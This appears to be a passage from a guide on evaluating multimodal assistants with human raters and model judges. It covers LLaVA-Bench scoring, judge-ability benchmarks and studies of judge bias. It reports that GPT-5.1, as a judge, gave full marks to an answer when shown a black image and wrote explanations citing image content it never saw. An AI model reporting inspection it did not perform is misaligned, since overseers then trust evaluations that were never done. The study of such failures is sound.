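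Fluent writing can hide errors from raters. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and Aji that found a single Elo rating gives too much weight to style and too little to factual accuracy. The instructions for *MONET* warn raters that long captions may sound detailed but contain invented content. Cheng and colleagues told raters to ignore length and style, but to prefer the shorter of two captions of similar quality if the other was clearly too long. Judging accuracy separately, as Xiong and colleagues did, is probably more effective than a warning, because good writing then can't make up for a factual error.

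### Why raters disagree

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement between raters into noise, which comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Carelessness and unclear guidelines both produce noise, but they need different remedies.

Careless raters are the easiest to detect. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), in which crowdworkers rated pairs of images, excluded anyone who failed attention checks. Cheng and colleagues discarded choices made in under five seconds. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, crowdworkers had to match at least 70% of the researchers' labels in a trial. This requirement is reasonable for factual questions, but for questions of taste it would remove people who honestly disagree with the researchers and make agreement look higher than it is.

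A vague guideline tends to produce a consistent pattern of disagreement. Suppose an answer gives the right buttons for a 6 a.m. start but doesn't mention that the door must be shut. If one rater rejects every answer with an omission like this and another accepts them all, both are careful, and the guideline needs a rule about omissions. After adding the rule, the team should score the affected answers from both assistants again.

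Careful raters with a clear guideline still disagree sometimes. When different people judged 400 of the caption pairs again, they agreed 78.2% of the time. Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differing views about which parts of an image matter most, though some were probably errors, since people easily miss details. One answer can also be better on some criteria and worse on others, as in 68.9% of the open-ended pairs in *Multi-Crit*. That share is not typical, because Xiong and colleagues selected pairs partly for such conflicts. Two careful raters can reach opposite verdicts on such a pair if one cares more about completeness and the other about accuracy.

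Agreement also depends on the subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared text-only research reports, and kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts.

Written reasons help to tell these causes apart. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a text-only study of answers to Arabic prompts, found no sign of rushed ratings, then examined the 50 answers with the widest disagreement. One answer had scores of 1, 1 and 5. The study classed this as a rater's mistake because one score didn't fit the reason given for it. Only a few of the 50 were like this.

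The appliance team can ask raters to give a short reason with every mark, then read the reasons wherever the votes split, before anyone reveals which assistant wrote which answer. The team should correct clear mistakes but leave differences of taste alone. If two raters find an answer clear and the third finds it too long, users may well disagree in the same way, and pressing the raters to agree would hide that.

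## Scoring answers with a model judge

The appliance team's three raters need about 20 hours to mark 200 answers, and would need another 20 hours or so whenever either company released a new version of its assistant. A model judge can mark the same answers in minutes. The team writes a prompt containing the question, the answer and the marking rule, sends it to a strong language model and uses a short program to read the mark from the reply.

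### What the judge receives and returns

| Format | What the judge receives | What it returns | Appliance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | The item and one answer | A grade or an accept/reject verdict | "Accept" |
| Pairwise comparison | The item and two answers | The better answer, or a tie | "Answer 2" |
| Scoring against a reference | The item, one answer and an answer accepted as good | A grade or verdict, often with the differences | "Reject: names the fan setting, not the grill" |
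| Rubric or checklist | The item, one answer and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion | "Names the hand-wash programme: yes. Avoids a hot wash: yes" |

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes single-answer scoring as a function:

s = Judge(question, image, answer)

Because the score s depends on only one answer, the team could add a third assistant later without scoring A and B again. But if the judge gives nearly every answer a 7 or an 8, the scores will hardly separate the assistants.

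Pairwise comparison misses fewer planted errors than single-answer scoring in some tests, but it requires many more judge calls as the number of models grows. For ten models, it takes 45 calls per item, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders, while single-answer scoring takes 10.

A reference answer gives the judge facts that it might otherwise get wrong. *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026) describes a judge based on Gemini 3 Pro that receives the task, the image, the correct answer, and the tested model's answer and justification. The judge compares the model's answer with the correct one, checks the justification for faulty logic or invented details, and returns a score from 0 to 5 with an analysis of the errors.

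Checklists suit instructions with several explicit requirements, because a grader can check each one separately. MIA-Bench has 400 image-prompt pairs of this kind and uses GPT-4o as the judge. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (Hong, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) shows one of these prompts, which asks for a short property advertisement for the room in the picture, with three selling points and no reference to its size or colour. An advertisement could meet all of these requirements and still describe a fireplace that isn't in the picture, so the checklist also needs a criterion for accuracy.

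Scoring criteria separately can reveal a fault that an overall score hides. In *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting*, Xie, Hua and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score detailed captions from LLaVA-1.5 in several ways. For factuality, the judge split each caption into single statements and marked each one true or false. For coverage, it tried to answer multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. For a third measure, CLAIR, it estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the caption and a reference caption were to describe the same image. VHR, a method for reducing invented details, raised the overall CLAIR score from 50.7 to 54.8. Factuality hardly changed (62.8 before, 62.5 after), but the captions lost detail, and coverage fell from 33.3 to 25.8.

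### A prompt for the appliance questions

The team is making a claim about acceptable answers and has a reference answer for every question, so it can use single-answer scoring with a reference. The judge receives the prompt below with the user's photo.

> You are marking an assistant's answer to a question about the attached photo of a household appliance.
>
> Accept the answer if a user who followed it would safely get the right result. Otherwise, reject it. The reference answer was checked against the manual. Accept different wording, and accept a different solution if the photo and the reference support it. Ignore length and style.
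>
> Question: Which setting browns the top of a lasagne?
>
> Reference answer: The grill setting, third from the left.
>
> Answer to mark: Turn the dial to the fan symbol, which heats the top of the dish.
>
> Give your reason in one or two sentences. Then write ACCEPT or REJECT alone on the last line.

The judge uses the same marking rule as the human raters, so the team can compare its verdicts with theirs. The prompt doesn't name the assistant. It also requires the reason before the verdict, because a language model writes its reply in order and a reason given afterwards can't influence the mark. Xie and colleagues' prompt for another test puts the scores before the explanation. The order matters less for models that already reason at length before replying.

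### LLaVA-Bench, step by step

LLaVA-Bench (2023), by Liu and colleagues, is an early and influential example of this kind of scoring for multimodal chat models. Both its parts, the 90 machine-written COCO questions and the 60 hand-picked In-the-Wild questions, use the same procedure:

1. Each image has a written description. For the COCO part, this consists of captions and object positions. For the In-the-Wild part, it is a long description written by hand.
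2. The candidate model receives the image and the question, and writes an answer.
3. A text-only version of GPT-4 receives the description and the question, and writes a reference answer.
4. Text-only GPT-4 then acts as the judge. It receives the question, the description and both answers, and gives each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It also explains its marks.
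5. The researchers average the marks over all the questions and compute a relative score:

relative score = 100 × (candidate's average mark) / (reference's average mark)

LLaVA scored 67.3% on the In-the-Wild part, BLIP-2 scored 38.1% and OpenFlamingo scored 19.1%. The lowest possible mark is 1, so no model can score 0%. If the reference answers averaged 8.5, a model with the lowest mark on every question would score 11.8%, not far below OpenFlamingo.

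LLaVA's overall figure also doesn't show how much its scores varied by question type. It scored 81.7% on complex reasoning but only 52.5% on detailed descriptions. Some of the reasoning questions may have depended more on general knowledge than on small details in the image.

Liu and colleagues describe the reference as an approximate upper bound because GPT-4 wrote it from a correct description. But the formula does not cap scores at 100%, so a candidate will exceed that if the judge gives its answers higher marks than the reference.

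The larger weakness is that the relative score depends on the reference's mark as well as the candidate's. If the candidate averages 7.0 and the reference 8.5, the relative score is 82.4%. If the judge gives the reference 8.0 instead, the relative score rises to 87.5%, even though the candidate's mark is unchanged.

A relative score can reverse a comparison, because the judge marks the reference again alongside each candidate. Suppose assistant A averages 7.0 beside a reference marked 8.5, and assistant B averages 6.8 beside the same reference marked 8.2. B's relative score is then 82.9% and A's is 82.4%, although B's own marks were lower. Anyone who reports a relative score should therefore publish the average marks of both the candidate and the reference.

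### Judging from a description or from the image

A text-only judge can't check anything the description omits. One LLaVA-Bench photo shows a full fridge, and one of the questions is whether the fridge contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt. LLaVA answered yes, which Liu and colleagues count as an error because the fridge held yogurt and strawberries separately. But their description gives the flavour of one yogurt cup as unknown, so a judge that relied on it could not have ruled out strawberry.

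The appliance team would have the same problem if an answer mentioned a child-lock light that the description left out. The judge might reject a true detail or accept an invented one.

The writer of a good description can zoom in, consult the manual and record a blurred digit, so the judge doesn't have to read the dial itself and risk misreading it. For this reason, researchers sometimes give only text to a judge model that can also accept images. In MMHal-Bench, a test for invented details, GPT-4o receives a list of the image's labelled contents and a human-written answer.

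A vision judge can check details that nobody thought to describe, but it can also misperceive the image, or perceive it well enough and still rely too much on the answer it is marking. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* separates these two errors. One 7-billion-parameter judge was wrong in 23.5% of cases. It misperceived the image in 9.4% and relied too much on the answer in 14.1%, so better perception alone would have left more than half of the errors. A version trained to check the image made fewer errors of both kinds and was wrong in 14.3% of cases.

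The appliance team can give its judge both the photo and a human-written reference answer. The reference supplies facts the judge might misread in the photo, and the photo lets the judge check anything the reference leaves out.

### One name, several tests

Researchers still report LLaVA-Bench results in 2026, but often with a different judge and different scoring criteria. Xie and colleagues used the In-the-Wild questions to test a method for reducing invented details. They gave GPT-4o the image and two answers, one from the original model and one from the same model with their method. GPT-4o gave each answer separate scores for accuracy, detailedness and naturalness.

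In *Beyond Logits*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score accuracy and detail. Hong and colleagues ran the set through LMMs-Eval, a shared evaluation program, using its default prompts.

| Source | Judge or protocol | Marks | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Text-only GPT-4 | One overall mark, relative to a reference | LLaVA: 67.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o with the image | Accuracy, detailedness and naturalness, 1 to 10 | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 5.45, 5.83 and 7.02 |
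| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 | Accuracy and detail, 10-point scale | LLaVA-1.5 with a decoding method called VCD: 4.30 and 4.75 |
| Hong and colleagues | LMMs-Eval default prompts | One score | LLaVA-1.6: 75.3 |

Converting these figures to a common scale doesn't make them comparable. An accuracy score of 5.45 out of 10 isn't equivalent to a relative score of 54.5%, because it is calculated without a reference answer's mark and leaves out helpfulness. The two LLaVA-1.5 rows differ in judge, criteria and decoding method, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

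Even scores from the same table may not be comparable. Xie and colleagues report an accuracy score of 5.23 for Qwen2-VL-7B, slightly below LLaVA-1.5-7B's 5.45, although Qwen2-VL-7B had a much lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (29.7% against 67.0%). This is likely because the judge marked each model only beside a modified version of itself, so it never saw a weak model next to a strong one. The scores can still be used to compare the two versions of one model. The modified LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 5.83 for accuracy, up from 5.45, a total gain of 23 marks over 60 questions, while its naturalness score fell slightly.

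The models being compared can also have different limits on answer length. Hong and colleagues studied diffusion models, which fill in a reply of fixed length in several passes. On LLaVA-Bench they set that length to 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, but ran the conventional models with the program's default settings. A judge that rewards detail could penalise the shorter answers.

The safest course is to rerun every model under one protocol instead of copying scores from other papers. Hong and colleagues did this for one of their baselines, LaViDa.

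### What to fix and publish

The appliance team should settle the following before it marks any answers, and publish it with the results:

- the judge's exact version, the service that ran it and the dates
- the full prompt, including any image, description or reference answer
- the temperature (which controls how random the replies are), the reasoning setting and any limit on reply length
- the number of runs per answer and the rule for combining them
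- the rule for turning a reply into a mark, including what happens when that fails
- every assistant's answer and the judge's complete replies

The exact settings matter because defaults can differ between judges. *VisionQ* (2026), which tests how well models judge the outputs of computer vision programs, gives the identifier used for each judge and notes that it queried Gemini 3.1 Pro later than the others. It set the temperature to 0 and left reasoning at each provider's default. Under those settings, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models replied with only a few tokens, while other judges wrote out their reasoning first, so comparing the judges partly means comparing their defaults.

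Extracting the mark from the reply can also introduce errors. If a prompt asks for two scores separated by a space and the judge writes "7/10 and 8/10", a program that takes the first two numbers would record 7 and 10. In the appliance prompt, a program that searches the whole reply for "ACCEPT" might find it in "I cannot ACCEPT this answer", so the program should read only the last line. If that line contains anything other than the mark, the team can run the judge once more and then have a person mark the answer. The team should report how often this happened for each assistant.

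*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), a study of how well models infer people's intentions, has a thorough release that includes the test material, prompts, judge configuration and scripts that produce every table. Its authors also locked the rubric with a digital fingerprint, which would change if anyone edited the text. The saved replies let other researchers check the marks against the answers even after a company withdraws the judge.

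### Benchmarks of judging ability

A team that needs a judge can consult benchmarks made for testing judges. Most consist of pairs of answers in which people have already marked the better one, and a judge's accuracy is the share of pairs where it picks the same answer. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

MLLM-as-a-Judge (2024) was an early example. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it as a test of single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison on image-understanding tasks. VL-RewardBench followed, with 1,247 samples covering general instructions, invented details and reasoning. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 answer pairs in six areas. The best judges tested on it, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% accuracy.

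*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, three of which involve generated images. The fourth, reasoning about images, is the closest to judging chat answers. In each of its pairs, the better answer has a correct result and sound reasoning, while the worse one has a wrong result or a major reasoning error. Every judge compares each pair in both orders and both verdicts count, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%.

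GPT-4o scored 51.9% on the reasoning task, hardly better than guessing, and GPT-5 scored 70.2%. *MJ1* (2026) reports 79.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer a suitable judge of the strongest models, especially on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. It may still work for easier questions and weaker models, but it needs testing before use.

They also found that agreement between judges and people was up to 12 points lower when both answers came from the same model. That matters for studies that compare two versions of one model, as Xie and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

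*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, sets judges a different task. It uses questions about videos, of the kind that an assistant for blind people might receive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered a correct answer to introduce a fault, such as a contradiction or a missing piece of evidence, and the judge had to identify the type of fault from a list of 12.

| Source | What the judge does | Judge | Accuracy |
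|---|---|---|---|
| Yasunaga and colleagues | Chooses the better of two answers | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% |
| Hu and colleagues | Chooses the better-reasoned answer about images | GPT-5 | 70.2% |
| *MJ1* | The same task | Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Identifies a planted fault, with up to two guesses | GPT-5.4 | 52.6% |
| *VisionQ* | Compares the outputs of computer vision programs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.6% |

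GPT-5.4's 52.6% is far above the 16.7% expected from two random guesses in a list of 12 labels. The judge may also notice that an answer is wrong but choose the wrong label, so it wouldn't necessarily accept the other 47.4% of faulty answers. The labels are imperfect too, as two people who checked 200 of the altered answers found the intended fault in about 95% of them.

The most accurate judge was not the most consistent. When Zhao and colleagues ran each judge three times with some randomness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict every time on 90.3% of the samples and GPT-5.4 on 65.9%.

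Small benchmarks can't rank judges of similar quality. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) names three main multimodal reward benchmarks, one of which, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, has only 170 samples. At that size, if two judges are each right about 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the gap in accuracy between them has to be about 10 points to exceed two standard errors. With 1,000 samples, it has to be about 4 points.

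### General models and models trained to judge

Instead of prompting a general model, a team can use a model trained specifically to judge. Some of these models write out a verdict. Others, usually called reward models, return only a number, and they learn from pairs of answers. In the usual method, as with Elo ratings, the probability that people would prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, point out that all the scores for a prompt can therefore shift up or down together, by a different amount for each prompt, so a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. The appliance team could use a reward model of this kind to find out which of two answers about an oven is better, but not whether either is acceptable, unless the team found a reliable cut-off from human labels.

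The evidence on the accuracy of model judges is mixed. *MJ1* describes a trained judge with 3 billion active parameters that had the best result on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3% over the benchmark's four tasks. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter reward model that had the highest average among open models on six benchmarks.

Other trained judges have done worse than general models. On the image-generation task in Multimodal RewardBench 2, ImageReward, trained on human preferences, scored 54.0%, while the general model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.1%. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specialised text judges, even those with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general models, although the paper's own much smaller trained judge did well. Developers of a trained judge usually choose which benchmarks to report, so a team should also test the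 judge on the team's own answers.

Li and colleagues tested how little training a reward model needs. They trained only a small scoring layer, with a few thousand parameters, on top of an unchanged Qwen3-VL. Each training pair was a caption from the web and an altered copy, for example with a red fence changed to blue. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, this reward model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. But on Multimodal RewardBench 2, prompting the same Qwen3-VL model to act as a judge worked better, scoring 64.6% against 59.9% for the reward model. The scoring layer is much cheaper to run, which matters for scoring millions of answers but not for a set of 200.

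Their other experiments show that a benchmark score can mislead. Two scoring layers trained on different halves of the altered captions had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points when judging invented details. Another layer scored lower on every reward benchmark, but using it to choose among captions reduced invented objects by 5.1 points.

By contrast, Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between a judge's accuracy on their benchmark and its success at choosing good outputs. The two findings may be compatible, since a benchmark can separate judges of very different strength and still be a poor guide for choosing between similar ones.

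For the appliance team, a strong general model is the more practical judge. It can follow the team's marking rule, use the reference answer and give reasons that a person can check. It should come from a company that built neither A nor B, since judges may favour models from their own family.

### Trying out judges on known cases

The team can then try three or four candidate judges on answers whose correct marks it already knows. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* chose its judges this way. Each candidate marked a set of known cases on two criteria, five times at temperature 0.

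| Judge | Correct on intent | Correct on appropriateness | Largest standard deviation over five runs | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 0.49 | $0.0400 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 96% | 0.40 | $0.0138 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | $0.0080 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0 | $0.0034 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.7% | 80% | 1.47 | $0.0028 |

The study used three inexpensive models as judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, because they were always right and gave the same case the same mark every time. GPT-5-mini failed, and its marks for the same case varied widely even at temperature 0.

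The known cases were probably easy, given so many perfect scores. They could rule out a bad judge but not rank the good ones. The appliance team should include near misses among its own cases, such as an answer that names the right programme but the wrong button, or one that gives correct steps in an unsafe order.

Price matters little for a set this small. At the rates in the table, marking 200 answers once would cost $0.68 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $8 with Claude Opus 4.7. The team can afford to run each candidate judge several times and choose the one that handles the near misses best.

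## Testing whether the judge checks answers against the image

A judge can mark the team's known cases correctly without using the photos. The prompt includes a reference answer, and "Turn the dial to the grill setting" is a sensible reply to a question about browning a lasagne whatever the photo shows. But if an assistant adds that the child lock is on, the judge has to check the panel in the photo to verify this. Three studies from 2026 tested whether judges check answers against the image. One changed the image, one withheld it and one planted errors in good answers. A team can copy all three methods.

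### Changing the image

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models as judges on 1,804 cases. Most cases have an image, a question and an answer written by a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions using images from 29 existing benchmarks. Twelve people then rejected any question that a model could answer without the image. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers then change the image or the question and have the judge score the same answer again.

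Five of the changes should lower the score. The researchers replaced the image with a black one or an unrelated one, deleted the question, replaced it with an unrelated one, or removed both the image and the question. They measured the drop with a figure they call Bias-Deviation:

Bias-Deviation = average of (first score − second score) / (first score − 1)

The lowest score is 1, so the denominator is the largest possible drop. A fall from 9 to 7 gives 2/8, or 0.25, and a fall from 9 to 1 gives 1. If the score stays the same or rises, the result is 0. The calculation leaves out answers that scored 1 the first time. An average of 0.25 could mean that every score fell a little, or that a quarter of the scores fell to 1.

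| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B, trained to judge | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |
| Average of all 26 models (4 of them in two modes) | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

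When given an unrelated image, GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by an average of only about 30% of the largest possible drop. General leniency can't explain this, because GPT-5.1 gave the lowest possible score when the question didn't fit the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always penalised an answer that didn't match the image, but was more lenient when the image showed nothing. Neither training a model to judge nor general ability solved the problem. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored only 0.276 with a black image and 0.337 with an unrelated one.

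The judges' written explanations show two faults. One question asks for a sum of numbers along a spiral. GPT-5.1 gave the answer 10 out of 10 both with the image and with a black image in its place, and its explanation for the black image still referred to "the spiral in the image". Asadi and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they asked GPT-5.1 questions without images. In another test, a photo of elephants replaced a financial report. The judge, a version of Qwen3-VL, mentioned the elephants but treated them as irrelevant to the task, although the answer depended on figures in the report. Clearer instructions seem more likely to help a judge that mentions the wrong image but disregards it than one that describes an image it wasn't given.

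The other four changes, such as adding a description of the image to the question or adjusting the image's brightness, should not affect the score. For these, Lee and colleagues used Bias-Conformity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the size of the score change to the largest possible change. If a score moves from 5 to 7, the largest possible change is 5 points (from 5 to 10), so the result is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A team needs both measures because a judge that gave every answer an 8 would have perfect Bias-Conformity but a Bias-Deviation of 0.

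Judges averaged between 0.835 and 0.905 on the four changes meant to be harmless. The lowest average was for altered images, but some of the alterations, such as mirroring the image or turning it upside down, can change the right answer to a question about positions. In a mirrored photo of the oven, the grill symbol would be third from the right.

### Instructions for a missing image

A judge whose prompt doesn't mention missing images has no instruction to lower the score when the image is missing. It may reasonably treat a black image as a failed upload and mark what it can, such as the arithmetic. It is also unclear how far the score should fall. An answer that was right for the original image is still right when that image is replaced with a black one. A judge that lowers the score from 9 to 5 because it can't check the answer has arguably responded correctly, but its Bias-Deviation is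 only 0.5. The test with an unrelated image is fairer because the judge can detect that the answer doesn't match the image.

Lee and colleagues tested the first objection by changing the prompt. In one version, they let the judge reply "N/A" if it couldn't assess the answer. In another, they told it to check the question, the image and the answer. In a third, they had it work through them step by step. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini, with its average Bias-Conformity on the four harmless changes in the last column.

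| Prompt | Black image | Unrelated image | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.111 | 0.183 | 0.916 |
| "N/A" allowed (answers it still scored) | 0.123 | 0.214 | 0.923 |
| Check every input | 0.225 | 0.315 | 0.913 |
| Check every input step by step | 0.372 | 0.399 | 0.889 |

The objection holds for one of the changes, removing both the image and the question. GPT-5 mini replied "N/A" in 87.3% of those cases, so its original scores there reflected the lack of that option more than a failure to detect the missing inputs. But it replied "N/A" for only 8.8% of the black images and 4.0% of the unrelated ones. Even if each "N/A" counts as a full penalty, its Bias-Deviation rises only to about 0.20 for black images and 0.25 for unrelated ones.

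Telling the judge to check step by step worked better. This more than tripled the figure for black images, but the judge still left out most of the expected penalty. The instruction also made the judge less consistent on harmless changes and less strict about unrelated questions, where its Bias-Deviation fell from 0.995 to 0.852. The results for Qwen3-VL are harder to use because the paper gives two very different figures for its original performance with unrelated images, 0.529 and 0.214.

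### When the more detailed answer is wrong

The no-image test that exposes weak questions can also show whether a judge relies on the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, with and without the image, and compared their choices with people's. On the 2024 benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.45% of the pairs with the image and 65.46% without it. On VL-RewardBench, removing the image lowered its score by 3.2 points.

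Such a small loss doesn't prove that the image had no effect. If the image changed as many verdicts from right to wrong as from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, so a team running this test should also count the verdicts that change.

To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the one that adds more explanations, facts, context or examples beyond a minimal reply. GPT-4o worked from the text alone, and its labels matched human labels on 91 of 100 pairs sampled from MLLM-as-a-Judge. The researchers then calculated each judge's accuracy separately for pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer and pairs where they had preferred the other one.

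| Judge | All pairs, with image | All pairs, no image | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 29.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 80.4% | 33.3% |

Zou and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns informativeness bias, which is 59 points for GPT-4o. In one example, the question is about the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, while the other gives an invented name and claims that it is carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model replied that the name couldn't be determined when asked the question directly. The researchers give several such cases but no overall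 rate, so it isn't clear how often a judge overlooks something it would have noticed if asked.

This did not show in the overall accuracy because people had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. A program that always chose that answer, without looking at the image, would score higher than every judge in the table. When the researchers balanced the data so that people had preferred the less informative answer in half the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. A respectable score on a benchmark for judges is therefore weak evidence that a judge checks the image, unless the benchmark includes enough cases in which the more detailed answer is wrong.

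More informative answers are usually longer, so the judges' bias toward them could simply be the known preference for long answers. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and filler, then kept only the pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so length explains part of the bias but not most of it. The lower figures may still be somewhat too high, because padding makes an answer worse to read and a judge could reject it for that reason.

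The human labels are a more serious problem because the method treats them as correct, so it can't detect people's own preference for detail. Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in the labels and corrected them by hand before running their tests. One question asked which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag. Both answers were to push it left, but people had preferred the longer one, whose reasoning was that the flag was to the right of the car and the car should therefore go left. If similar mistakes remain, judges that share this preference for detail look more accurate than they are.

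The labels could also make the bias look larger than it is. People may have preferred some shorter answers because they were more direct, not because the longer ones were false. A judge that chose the longer answer in those cases may have checked the image properly and preferred more detail. Common judging prompts also ask for "depth" and "level of detail", so a judge that rewards them is partly following instructions. The 59 points therefore combine neglect of the image with a preference for detail, in unknown proportions. Separating the two would require pairs in which someone has confirmed that the more detailed answer contains a false statement about the image.

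### Comparing both answers with a corrected version

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called BIRCH, which makes the judge check the details before it chooses:

1. The judge revises each answer against the image, correcting mistakes and removing claims that the image doesn't support.
2. It merges the two revised answers into one, called the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

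For example, if an answer says that a photo shows a Boeing 747 but the aircraft's model isn't clear from the photo, the anchor reads "a commercial airliner". Comparing the two makes it easier to see that "Boeing 747" is unsupported.

BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, so it was still wrong more than half the time. BIRCH's first two steps take one extra model call, which roughly doubled the time per pair in a test with LLaVA-OneVision, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

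Weaker models gained less, probably because they missed more of the errors when writing the anchor. Strong models can miss them too. In one case, the correct number of likes on a chart was 5,200 million, but a longer answer gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into the anchor and then chose that answer because it matched the anchor.

A simpler method, in which the judge answers the question itself and uses its reply as the reference, slightly lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy, to 65.1%. The model got better at rejecting false details but also rejected true ones that its own answer had left out. In one case, it rejected a correct answer about "No Entry" signs because the answer also said where the signs stood.

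The appliance team's references could cause the same problem. They come from people who checked the manual, so they are more trustworthy than an anchor written by the judge, but many are only one line long. The judge may reject a true remark about the panel because it isn't in the reference. The team can add a sentence to the judge's prompt: "If the answer contains details that the reference doesn't mention, check them against the photo." The team then needs to test whether the judge does this.

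### Planting errors in good answers

When a team plants errors in answers, it knows exactly what is wrong with each one. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, used this method to build FOCUS, a set of more than 4,000 altered outputs, of which 1,726 are answers to questions about images and the rest are generated images. For the answers, the researchers took 600 items from seven benchmarks, including VisIT-Bench and WildVision. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a good answer to each item and then made altered versions. People reviewed the alterations, rejected those that were too obvious, and sorted the others into 1,253 real errors and 473 harmless edits, such as paraphrases.

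| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 500 | Strawberries on a table become raspberries |
| Semantic interpretation | 178 | Uneasy people leaning away from an argument now lean in and take notes |
| Visual reasoning | 388 | A target of 25% on a billboard becomes 20%, and the later sums change to match |
| Long-form generation | 187 | A woman with bare hands wears leather gloves in a story about the image |

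Khan and colleagues tested four models as judges in several formats. When a judge scored one answer at a time, they counted an error as missed if the altered answer got the same score as the original. When a judge compared the two answers, they counted a miss if it didn't choose the original, and they ran each comparison in both orders. When a judge had the original as a reference, they counted a miss if it gave the altered answer full marks.

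| Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, basic prompt | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| One answer, separate criteria | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| One answer with a reference | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |
| Two answers, basic prompt | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Two answers, separate criteria | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |

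*Percentage of planted errors missed in answers about images.*

When the judges scored one answer at a time, they had the most trouble with visual grounding and semantic interpretation, where an otherwise fluent answer contains a small mismatch. Comparing two answers greatly reduced these failures, presumably because the difference between strawberries and raspberries is easier to notice when both answers are visible. Adding a general scoring rubric to the single-answer prompt didn't help, and Claude's miss rate rose from 41.6% to 47.6%. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged, so the appliance team could catch some errors that the scores miss by reading the explanations too.

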